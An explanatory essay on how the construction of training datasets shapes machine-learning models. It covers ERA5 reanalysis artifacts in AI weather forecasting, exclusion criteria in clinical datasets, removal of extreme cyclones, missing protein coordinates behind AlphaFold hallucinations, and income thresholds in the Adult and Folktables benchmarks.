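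Lam and colleagues ran GraphCast from both kinds of starting state. It did better from 00 and 12 UTC, and the advantage lasted into the longer forecasts. Rasp and colleagues put the difference at up to 5 percent of the root mean squared error. GraphCast's lead over HRES on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns was about 7 to 14 percent, so a 5 percent advantage that came from the starting state rather than the model's skill would be a substantial part of that lead.

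But look-ahead may not explain the whole difference. HRES also had somewhat smaller errors at 00 and 12 UTC, even though its look-ahead is the same all day. That gap narrowed to within about 2 percent as the forecasts got longer.

To keep the comparison fair, Lam and colleagues scored only forecasts that started at 06 or 18 UTC. They checked these forecasts only every 12 hours, so that the ERA5 states used as the correct answers also had three hours of look-ahead. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) tested a later Google DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one. They found a consistent advantage for forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC, and adopted Lam and colleagues' starting times of 06 and 18 UTC. ECMWF's competing forecasts had three to five hours of look-ahead in the test year, so any remaining advantage went to ECMWF.

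WeatherBench 2 kept start times of 00 and 12 UTC because some important comparison forecasts existed only for those times and most earlier AI evaluations had used them. This does little harm when ranking AI models that all start from ERA5. For comparisons with physical forecasting, the benchmark includes forecasts that ECMWF made by running ERA5's own forecast model from ERA5 states. These have the same look-ahead as the AI forecasts, so they are a fairer baseline than HRES in that respect, though their model is older and coarser than HRES's.

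### Jumps at 09 and 21 UTC

ECMWF fits each window separately to a different set of observations, so the end of one window doesn't quite match the start of the next. In ERA5, the whole atmosphere shifts slightly at 09 and 21 UTC.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCast-ODE*, noticed sudden rises in error at those hours in five-day forecasts. To find the cause, they computed the energy of the air in ERA5, dividing it into internal energy (heat), latent heat stored in water vapor, potential energy and kinetic energy. The kinetic energy of a kilogram of air is

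$$k = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds. They added this up through the depth of the atmosphere and followed it hour by hour. The energy changed smoothly within each window and jumped between windows, which real air does not do on a schedule.

Most AI weather models forecast in six-hour steps, which makes the jumps less noticeable. If the true temperature rises by 0.3 degrees an hour and the boundary adds a spurious 0.1 degrees, the jump makes up a quarter of the recorded change over one hour but only about 5 percent over six. An hourly model also uses each prediction as the input to the next, so it can build on a spurious change many times during a long forecast.

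He and colleagues therefore trained FlowCast-ODE on six-hour steps first and then fine-tuned it on hourly data. The energy in its forecasts was smoother than in ERA5, but its errors still grew faster around 09 to 10 and 21 to 22 UTC. Some of that growth may come from the scoring, because a forecast that stays smooth when ERA5 jumps is scored as less accurate.

In *HourGlass*, Clare, Gahlen and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. The HourGlass model, from ECMWF and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, takes two forecast states six hours apart and fills in the hours between them. A version trained on ERA5 reproduced the jumps, so the team switched to ECMWF's operational forecasts, each of which is one continuous run of the physical model. For the global version, they used hours 12 to 29 of each forecast and made sure that no training example crossed from one forecast to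 another.

They also tried pre-training on ERA5 and fine-tuning on the forecasts, but the result was only about as smooth as training on forecasts alone. Fine-tuning seems to have removed most of what the model had learned about the jumps, so they trained on forecasts alone, which was simpler. Forecast data would be a worse choice for a model that makes the whole forecast, because the physical model's skill would limit the skill of the trained model. HourGlass gets the states at both ends from another AI model and only has to learn how the weather changes between them.

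### The cold stratosphere of 2000 to 2006

*Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons et al., 2020) reports that ERA5's lower stratosphere is too cold from 2000 to 2006. The forecast model tends to be too cold there. From 2006, there were enough measurements of how the atmosphere bends navigation satellite signals to limit this bias. For the years just before, ECMWF had used unsuitable settings for the expected forecast errors (the counterpart of $\sigma_f$ in the formula above), so the bias remained in ERA5.

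ECMWF reran those seven years with the settings it had used for 1979 to 1999 and released the result as ERA5.1, according to the dataset page at UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research. The standard ERA5 files still contain the bias, so a developer has to know about ERA5.1 and substitute it for those years.

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) did so in *AIFS-SUBS* for ECMWF's AI model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, replacing all levels at pressures of 300 hectopascals or less, from about 9 kilometers up. Without the replacement, the model would have learned from an artificially cold stratosphere in 7 of the 41 years in its main training period. The cold bias matters more at this range than for next week's weather, because stratospheric disturbances can influence the surface for weeks. GraphCast's training, by contrast, gave levels at 50 hectopascals or less only 0.66 percent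 of the total weight in the penalty.

Users of ERA5 sometimes get details about it wrong. Schloer and colleagues describe the bias as warm, although their remedy works whether it is warm or cold. The papers on GraphCast, WeatherBench 2 and FlowCast-ODE all give the forecast model's version as 42r1, while ECMWF's documentation gives 41r2.

### Rainfall from short forecasts

Measurements constrain ERA5's precipitation much less than its temperatures. Rasp and colleagues note that ERA5 does not directly assimilate precipitation observations, such as those from radar, and that its values often differ greatly from rain gauge readings. The totals come from short forecasts that ECMWF starts at 06 and 18 UTC each day. Observations of temperature, wind and humidity affect the initial conditions of those forecasts, but the forecast model calculates how much rain falls.

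Lam and colleagues left precipitation out of GraphCast's scores because of known biases in ERA5's precipitation data, and Price and colleagues left precipitation out of GenCast's main results. Rasp and colleagues scored precipitation forecasts against ERA5 but called the result a placeholder until better data could be used.

Although rain was left out of the test, GraphCast was still trained to predict ERA5's rainfall, with a tenth of the weight given to air temperature near the ground. Its rain forecasts are therefore predictions of how much rain the 2016 version of the IFS would have produced, and a better score against ERA5 would mean a closer imitation of that model.

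### Why cyclone winds come out too low

GraphCast and GenCast use ERA5 on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometers at the equator. The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone blow in a ring around the eye that can be narrower than one grid cell. Typhoon Halong, the strongest cyclone of 2019, had sustained winds of 85 meters per second according to Price and colleagues. Suppose that winds of this strength fill a band 10 kilometers wide, and that the other 18 kilometers of the cell average 45. The average across the cell is

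$$\frac{10 \times 85 + 18 \times 45}{28} \approx 59 \text{ meters per second}.$$

If the cell lies over the eye, the average wind can be close to zero, because the winds on opposite sides blow in opposite directions. Averaging over a wide area also raises the central pressure, because the lowest pressure is confined to a small one.

4D-Var fits a run of the forecast model to the measurements, and no run on a 31-kilometer grid can contain a 10-kilometer band of extreme wind, so more observations would not fix this. Rasp and colleagues found that HRES, with a grid of about 9 kilometers, generally has more energy at small scales than ERA5, probably because of its finer resolution.

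Training can weaken the winds further. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of an island, bringing an east wind of 40 meters per second in one case and a west wind of 40 in the other. A model that minimizes squared error predicts the average of the two, which is no wind. GraphCast's predicted wind speeds are too low on average, increasingly so in longer forecasts. Price and colleagues found almost no such bias in GenCast, because each of its forecasts represents one possible outcome rather than an average. But GenCast's forecasts have only about as much fine detail as ERA5, so the grid still limits their winds unless someone corrects them after training.

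The averaging preserves a storm's position much better than its intensity. Lam and colleagues compared forecast tracks for 2018 to 2021 with IBTrACS, the international archive of observed tropical cyclone tracks and intensities, and found that GraphCast had a lower median position error than HRES. For Hurricane Laura in 2020, Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on ERA5 at the same resolution, forecast the track reasonably well but underestimated the storm's winds.

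### What a complete record made possible

Despite these faults, the models would hardly exist without the dataset. GraphCast needs a value for every variable at every grid point, at the start and at each later step, and no collection of raw measurements provides that. Rasp and colleagues explain that they used ERA5 as the reference because weather stations are scarce in some regions and vary in quality, and a station in a valley may poorly represent the 28-kilometer cell around it.

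ERA5 also uses the same forecast model throughout. ECMWF updates its operational system once or twice a year, so an archive of operational analyses mixes many versions, and an AI model trained on it could learn the effects of an upgrade as if they were changes in the weather. ERA5 is still not fully consistent, because the observations it uses improve over the decades. In early work on GraphCast, Lam and colleagues added the years 1959 to 1978 to the training data and found little benefit.

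Look-ahead is an advantage when the aim is to reconstruct the past. A measurement from 08 UTC helps establish what the weather was at midnight, so it makes sense to use it in a historical record. Look-ahead becomes a problem only when someone uses that record to test how well a model would have forecast the day.

GraphCast beat HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length, and took under a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. GenCast beat ECMWF's set of 50 parallel forecasts on 97.4 percent of 1,320 such combinations. Both studies scored each system against its own center's or dataset's estimate of the weather, so the percentages are a weaker measure of accuracy at a particular weather station. The cyclone tracks are stronger evidence because IBTrACS is separate from ERA5. Mozaffari and colleagues criticize the reliance on ERA5 but expect it to last until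 models trained only on observations perform comparably.

### Starting from a newer analysis

Forecasters can't start a live forecast from ERA5 because the preliminary version comes out about five days late and the final one after two to three months. They have to start from an operational analysis, which differs from the data the AI model learned from. Schloer and colleagues describe the differences at ECMWF in 2026. ERA5 uses IFS version 41r2 on a 31-kilometer grid, while the operational analysis uses version 50r1 at about 9 kilometers. ERA5 also takes its sea temperatures and sea ice from outside datasets, whereas the newer system updates them along with the atmosphere.

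A model trained on ERA5 may forecast worse when it starts from an analysis made with a newer physical model, even if that analysis is closer to the real weather. Suppose ERA5's physical model made the air over some ocean half a degree too cold, and the newer one doesn't. The trained model would treat the correct temperature as unusually warm and may predict cooling that never comes.

Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, tested five AI models, including GraphCast, on 24 starting dates in 2023. Forecasts generally had larger errors when they started from the US Global Forecast System's analysis or an AI-generated one than when they started from ERA5. The team measured errors against ERA5, which favors forecasts that start from it. They attribute the difference to compatibility with the training data rather than to ERA5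 being more accurate.

Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each scored very similarly whether the forecasts started from ERA5 or from ECMWF's operational analysis. The version of GraphCast they used had been fine-tuned on operational data, but Pangu-Weather had not. The effect was milder than with the American analysis, most likely because ECMWF's analysis comes from a later version of the system that made ERA5, while the American one comes from a different forecast model. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on which center's analysis the forecaster uses, and it can change whenever that center upgrades its system.

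Schloer and colleagues fine-tuned AIFS-SUBS on ERA5 from 2015 to 2019 and operational analyses from 2020 to 2024. The operational analyses came from several IFS versions, which should make the model less sensitive to the next IFS upgrade. But fine-tuning also makes the model's skill depend on ECMWF's analyses, so they kept a second version trained only on ERA5.

Seo and colleagues left the AI models unchanged and adjusted the starting state until a short forecast from it agreed better with observations. This removed much of the extra error. But in their main experiments, the adjustment used observations from up to six hours after the starting time, compared with three hours for HRES, so a forecaster working in real time should expect a smaller gain.

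## Records left out of the dataset

Imputation estimates a missing value but keeps the row, and an allocation flag can mark the estimate. An exclusion criterion removes the whole row, leaving nothing to flag. How much this harms a model depends mainly on whether the exclusion rule is related to the answer the model should learn.

### How missing records change the learned rate

If a hospital loses a random half of the records it uses to train a model to predict which patients have a certain disease, the remaining half has about the same disease rate. The model has fewer examples to learn from, but the loss doesn't bias its predictions in one direction. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* illustrates this with a simulated trial that assigned treatment at random. Excluding the treated half of the patients left a smaller but still representative sample, so the prediction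 model's measured accuracy was the same as if nobody had received treatment.

If the hospital instead removes everyone over 80, and age is one of the model's inputs, the model can still learn the correct rate for 50-year-olds. But it has no examples of patients over 80, so its predictions for them depend on how it extends the pattern from younger patients.

Removal distorts the learned rate itself when it depends on the outcome. Among patients with the same inputs, let $p$ be the true share who have the disease. Let $k_1$ be the share of records the hospital keeps for patients with the disease, and $k_0$ the share it keeps for patients without it. The disease rate in the remaining records is

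$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p\,k_1}{p\,k_1 + (1-p)\,k_0}.$$

If the rule ignores the outcome, $k_1$ equals $k_0$, the two cancel, and the formula gives $p$. That covers both the random loss and the age limit, at least for patients young enough to remain in the file. Now suppose 10 percent of patients have the disease, and the hospital drops half of them and nobody else:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.053.$$

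The model learns a rate of 5.3 percent instead of 10 percent. The same rule filtered the held-out test records, so their rate is also 5.3 percent and the model looks accurate.

The rule multiplies the true odds by $k_1/k_0$, which is 1/2 here and turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 18. If that ratio is the same for all patients, the model still ranks them in the right order, and a developer who knows the ratio can correct the predictions by doubling the predicted odds.

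The ranking also goes wrong if the ratio differs between groups. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns about datasets that exclude patients with a second condition unless they also have the disease. For those patients $k_0$ is zero and the formula gives 100 percent, so a model would learn that the second condition proves the disease.

### Hospital stays that end too soon

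MIMIC is a widely used family of public databases with records from the intensive care units (ICUs) of a Boston hospital. Researchers who use it to predict deaths often exclude short stays because they provide little data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) starts with 65,366 first ICU stays by adults and keeps the 31,142 that lasted at least 48 hours. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* excludes 304 stroke patients with less than 48 hours of data and keeps 3,489 hospitalizations.

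| | All ICU patients | Stroke patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths kept | 59% | 82% |
| Share of survivors kept | 46% | 94% |
| Death rate before the 48-hour rule | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| Death rate after the 48-hour rule | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Excluding ICU patients with short stays raised the death rate among those who remained, because most of the excluded patients had recovered enough to leave. Nearly the same rule lowered the death rate in the stroke data, because about a third of the patients with short records had died.

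Both rates are suitable for a model that doctors use only on patients who are still in the ICU after 48 hours, and the first paper limits its model to those patients. The rates can be wrong if a hospital runs such a model at admission, when nobody knows who will stay that long.

*Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) excludes MIMIC patients who died in the ICU, along with stays under one day or over 21 days, and describes the remaining patients as representative of ICU patients in general. The study examines what influences length of stay, so excluding the longest stays also selects patients by the outcome being studied.

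Researchers may repeat earlier studies' exclusions to keep their results comparable. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) excludes burn patients and repeat ICU stays. There are medical reasons for both, but the paper also cites consistency with earlier risk scores.

To see how much such choices affect a model, Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, used the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which pools records from more than 70 US institutions. They made four either-or decisions about the data:

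- whether to identify COVID patients by lab test or by diagnosis code
- which of two definitions of a hospital stay to use
- whether to link a stay to a positive test from the previous 7 days or the previous 10
- whether to drop records without an exact admission time

This gave them 16 versions of the dataset, all defensible. They trained models on each version to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every version. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 for logistic regression and from 0.63 to 0.86 for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. The decision about admission times usually mattered most.

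Some of that range comes from the test data, since a model can score higher because the patients in one version are easier to tell apart. Haghighathoseini and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. Even so, anyone comparing two published COVID models would have trouble telling whether a difference in scores came from a better method or a different exclusion rule.

Some exclusions are plainly right. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested eleven filters on an older version of MIMIC, in which the highest recorded heart rate is 9,999,999 beats per minute. Removing 507 impossible readings out of 1,158,296 lowered the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4.

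Excluding patients entirely because of gaps in their monitoring data was riskier. Subedar and colleagues think such gaps often reflect severe illness, transfers or procedures. When they dropped patients missing at least 10 percent of their hourly values, average heart rate and blood pressure in the remaining sample were higher among patients who died and lower among survivors than before. They report in one passage that this improved mortality prediction and in another that it made prediction worse, so the change in the mix of patients is the firmer result.

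### What happened when researchers removed the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed records to see what abilities a weather model would lose without them. A *gray swan* is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA that forecasts in six-hour steps, and trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They chose it partly because it takes little compute to train, though training each version still took about a week on four GPUs.

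Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centers. Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, including a lot of ordinary weather, because each sample is a snapshot of the whole planet. To check whether losing the ordinary weather mattered, they built a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by keeping all the strong cyclones and removing other samples at random.

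They trained five models on each of five training sets, 25 in total, starting each model from different random numbers. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

| Training set | What was removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random control | A random 25 percent, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full set |
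| No strong cyclones | Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Storms stall at about 980 hectopascals or weaken |
| None in the western Pacific | Strong cyclones in that basin | Pacific storms intensify, but less than with the full set |
| None in the North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in that basin | Atlantic storms intensify, but less than with the full set |

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts made after training on the full set, and almost all of those made after training on the control set, predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, but about a day late. When strong cyclones were left out of training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals within five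 days.

A forecaster would have had no warning of this failure. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms and the intensity of weaker cyclones about as accurately as the others did. Their forecasts for Lee looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate Category 3 storm. A held-out test that averages over the globe gives almost no weight to the few places and hours where the models were wrong.

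The training set without strong tropical cyclones contained many storms with equally low pressure outside the tropics, but these did not help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapor, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong cyclones from another tropical basin did help. The models trained without western Pacific cyclones forecast intensification for all 13 Pacific storms in the test, and for 3 of them did about as well as the models trained on everything. The remaining shortfall may reflect fewer training examples, since the western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong cyclones.

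Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet cannot extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Some of the stalling could instead come from the removal rule, because it also filters training examples by their outcome. Each example pairs the weather now with the weather six hours later. Suppose storms at 990 hectopascals are equally likely to deepen to 984 or weaken to 994. The rule removes every example that ends at 984, so a model trained on the remaining examples learns to predict that storms at 990 will weaken.

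Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned a cyclone's physics. Higher up in a real cyclone, the pull toward the low-pressure center nearly balances the forces from the wind's rotation. ERA5 shows this balance, but none of the FourCastNet versions they checked reproduced it within about 200 kilometers of the center, even those that forecast strong storms well. For forecasting strong storms, having the right examples evidently mattered more than obeying this physical constraint.

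### Weather records broken after the training data ended

A cutoff date also excludes data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another AI model trained on ERA5, on weather more extreme than anything in their training period. For each grid cell and calendar month, the researchers looked for values in 2020 that broke the record for 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though records in neighboring cells often came from the same event.

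Across all weather on land, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's physical model, at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models tested forecast wind better. When only record-breaking weather was counted, HRES was better for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. For example, a model that never forecast above an old record of 40°C would be at least one degree too low on a day that reached 41°C and at least three degrees too low on a day that reached 43°C.

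A model's forecasts can also look capped because of how researchers choose the test cases. These AI models are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so their forecasts tend to look too mild on days chosen for their extreme outcomes. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison using cases in which the *forecast* broke the record, and HRES still did better than the AI models. The results for 2018 were similar.

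Smoothing in AI weather forecasts adds to the errors caused by missing records. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compares forecasts from six AI models and from physical models 10 to 15 days ahead. The AI models did better on several standard measures but generally missed more extreme heat than ECMWF's physical model, largely because their maps were too smooth. Some newer models avoided much of this smoothing because developers changed how they built and trained them, so some missed heat waves result from model design or training rather than gaps in the data.

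### Forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

A dataset can also be too old to represent ordinary weather today. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts of winter land temperatures from late 2020 to early 2025. Forecasts from a newer version of FourCastNet were too cold by 0.35°C two days ahead and 0.45°C nine days ahead. Those from Pangu-Weather were too cold by 0.26°C and 0.07°C at the same lead times. The forecast temperatures most resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and the midpoint of both models' training periods was about 25 years before the forecasts.

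The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts were 0.91°C too cold on average, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. In the training data, temperatures at least as low as the coldest tenth of recent winters were two to three times as common as temperatures at least as high as the hottest tenth.

The starting states may explain some of the bias in both models. The forecasts started from the American GFS analysis, while Landsberg and Barnes measured the errors against ERA5, and such a mismatch can make forecasts worse on its own.

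ACE2, an AI climate model from the research institute Ai2, doesn't have this problem because it ran continuously from 1940 without new weather data. It was still 0.35°C too cold for 1996 to 2010, even though its inputs included carbon dioxide levels. Its developers had held out those 15 years but trained it on most of the warmer years that followed, so the test did not require predictions outside the range of climates in its training data. Its predictions seem to have drifted toward the average of that data, which centered on about 1975. Including a few recent years in a dataset may therefore not be enough to prevent this bias when a long run of older years outweighs them.

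### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 millimeters of rain fell in 12 hours across a square 100 kilometers wide around the city. The highest value for that area in the training data of the leading AI models was 33 millimeters. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains this as *translocation*, meaning learning from similar events in other regions, rather than extrapolation. The storm was an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contained many similar cyclones elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more.

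To test this, they fine-tuned GraphCast on ten years of ERA5 in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimeters per 12 hours and left the Dubai records unchanged. If GraphCast had learned to forecast the Dubai rain from weaker local storms, the cap should not have affected its forecast. Instead, the forecast fell to just over 30 millimeters. The fine-tuned model still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly, and its global scores over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed.

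The experiment shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one place to other places. It doesn't show what GraphCast would have forecast if the stronger storms had been missing, because the cap trained the model on false values, as capped salaries do, instead of giving it no values for those storms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would mean removing the storms and training GraphCast from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

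GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. That data included a cyclone with 126 millimeters in 12 hours, but for five later storms with 90 to 100 millimeters, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60. FuXi, which smooths fine detail more, produced forecasts for Dubai that stayed below 33 millimeters five days ahead but reached 44 one day ahead. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme event even when its training data include a stronger one, because it smooths fine detail or has few examples.

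### Can models go beyond their training records?

The two experiments by Sun's team both indicate that a model can forecast an event unprecedented in one place if it has learned from similar events of that strength elsewhere, and that it does much worse if it hasn't. The evidence that models cannot extrapolate at all is weaker, because it comes mainly from one model that had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. The Dubai paper also acknowledges that some extrapolation may be possible.

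Some models do produce events more extreme than those in their training data when asked. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on a decade of rainfall in southeast Texas, withholding the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first hours of each withheld storm and told it to generate an extreme one. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 percent of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity.

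But StormGen was told to produce an extreme storm, and a weather forecaster isn't. It can show a city what a very bad storm might look like, which is useful for designing drains, but the test didn't measure whether it could recognize which storms would become extreme. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) also searched for an extreme on purpose. It made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Since that storm never happened, there are no observations to check it against.

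Models perform better under new conditions when those conditions are close to the ones in their training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an AI ocean model on the climate of 6,000 years ago. That climate differs from today's mostly in its patterns, and simulating it doesn't require values far outside the training data. The model reproduced the large-scale climate and the seasons, but simulated deep-ocean processes less well. Further training that improved its standard scores didn't always improve its results on the ancient climate.

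The harm from deleting extreme records depends on which records are deleted as well as how many. If a dataset lacks one region's worst storms, a model can partly compensate by learning from similar storms in other regions. Many outlier filters, however, discard every record beyond a fixed threshold, which leaves no comparable storms from any region for the model to learn from.

### Protein regions without coordinates

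The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, and an entry gives the positions of their atoms. But some stretches of a protein are *disordered*, meaning they have no fixed shape. Most experiments combine the signal from many copies of a molecule. A disordered stretch takes a different shape in each copy, so its signal blurs and scientists leave out its coordinates. One entry, for a nuclear pore complex, lacks coordinates for 1,854 residues.

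This is removal by outcome, since the archive has coordinates for a stretch only when it holds still. Suppose a stretch is ordered in two experiments and disordered in eight. Only the two ordered cases have coordinates, so $k_0$ is zero in the formula above and the stretch appears ordered 100 percent of the time. An entry normally still lists the full sequence, so a developer can see which residues are missing.

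Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and it usually predicted disordered regions as long, loose ribbons. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that its successor produced compact, plausible but false structure there instead. AlphaFold 3 uses *diffusion*, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step. This produces sharp local detail even where the model is uncertain about the overall arrangement. Coordinates for disordered regions were missing from the training data of both models, so the gaps alone don't explain the false structure. The gaps left both models without a correct answer to learn for those regions, and the new design changed what was predicted there.

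Abramson and colleagues filled the gap with structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins. Disordered regions usually appear in these predictions as extended loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate the loops, which greatly reduced the invented structure. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) explains that this helps because stable regions tend to pack tightly, while disordered ones stay extended and exposed to their surroundings. Abramson and colleagues also changed how AlphaFold 3 ranks its candidate predictions, to favor those with more exposed surface.

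AlphaFold 3 still predicts order in some disordered regions. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared its predictions for 72 proteins with DisProt, a database of disordered proteins. They classified 22 percent of residues as hallucinations, but this includes ordered regions predicted as disordered, so the share wrongly predicted as ordered is probably lower. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 usually gives falsely ordered regions very low confidence, which helps users who check the scores.

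The added loops are not measurements either. A disordered region moves among many shapes, and an extended loop is only one way to draw it. Biologists who know the convention read the loop as a sign that the region has no fixed structure, but a program that calculates distances from the predicted coordinates would treat the loop as the region's actual shape.

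## What the label counts as the answer

The loops that AlphaFold 3 draws for disordered regions are correct only by convention, as are many ordinary training labels. A model learns the average result of the labeling rule, so if the rule discards information such as a person's exact income, the model can't recover it from the labels.

A *threshold* turns a number into a yes or no, as a pass mark does. A *category* needs a rule for borderline cases, such as whether someone on unpaid leave has a job. A *proxy* stands in for something nobody recorded, as when a school uses library loans to measure how much its pupils read. A *measurement protocol* specifies how to take a reading, such as having patients sit quietly before a blood pressure test.

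### The $50,000 threshold in Adult

The Adult dataset, extracted from the 1994 Current Population Survey, is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it. Adult's documentation names the source only as the "1994 Census database," so they had to work out which survey it came from and match its columns against more than 400 candidate variables. Their reconstruction, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows to Adult's 48,842 and keeps each person's income in dollars.

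The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 was a high threshold, especially for Black people and women. A model that answered "no" for everyone would be right most of the time. The table compares that strategy with logistic regression, a simple standard model.

| Group | Share earning $50,000 or less | Accuracy of logistic regression | Gain over always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
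| Everyone | 76% | 85% | about 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 points |

The model is most accurate for Black people and women, but most of that accuracy comes from the threshold. The model adds less accuracy for those two groups than it does overall.

The threshold also affects how unequal two groups look. Suppose log income is normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the median incomes are $30,000 and $20,000.

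| Threshold | Higher-paid group above it | Lower-paid group above it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 60.3% | 37.5% | 22.8 points | 1.6 |
| $50,000 | 23.3% | 9.5% | 13.8 points | 2.4 |
| $100,000 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 3.2 points | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold makes the groups look more equal when compared by difference and less equal when compared by ratio, although everyone's income is the same in every row.

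Fairness researchers often measure a model's fairness by the difference in its results between groups. *Demographic parity* requires a model to predict "yes" equally often for each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to predict "yes" for the same share of the people in each group whose true answer is "yes." Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold in IPUMS Adult from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model at each step. Accuracy and the gaps between groups on both criteria varied substantially.

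They also tested three ways of making a model fairer, which change the input data, the training or the finished model's decisions. Enforcing either standard reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A researcher who used only the standard version of Adult could therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, without realizing that the loss is small partly because so few people in either group earn more than $50,000.

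### Five new tasks and their rules

Ding and colleagues built Folktables to replace the Adult dataset. Folktables draws on the American Community Survey, covers every state, and comes with five ready-made tasks. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on the 2018 data.

| Task | The label is "yes" if the person | People included | Always giving the more common answer | Gradient boosting |
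|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | has an income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, with an income above $100 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | has public health insurance | Under 65, with an income below $30,000 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | lived at the same address a year ago | Over 18 and under 35 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | is employed | Over 16 and under 90 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
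| ACSTravelTime | commutes for more than 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Ding and colleagues chose some of these rules to make a good test. They restricted ACSMobility to young adults to make the task harder, because over 90 percent of Americans live where they did a year earlier. They set the commuting threshold at the national median, which divides workers about evenly.

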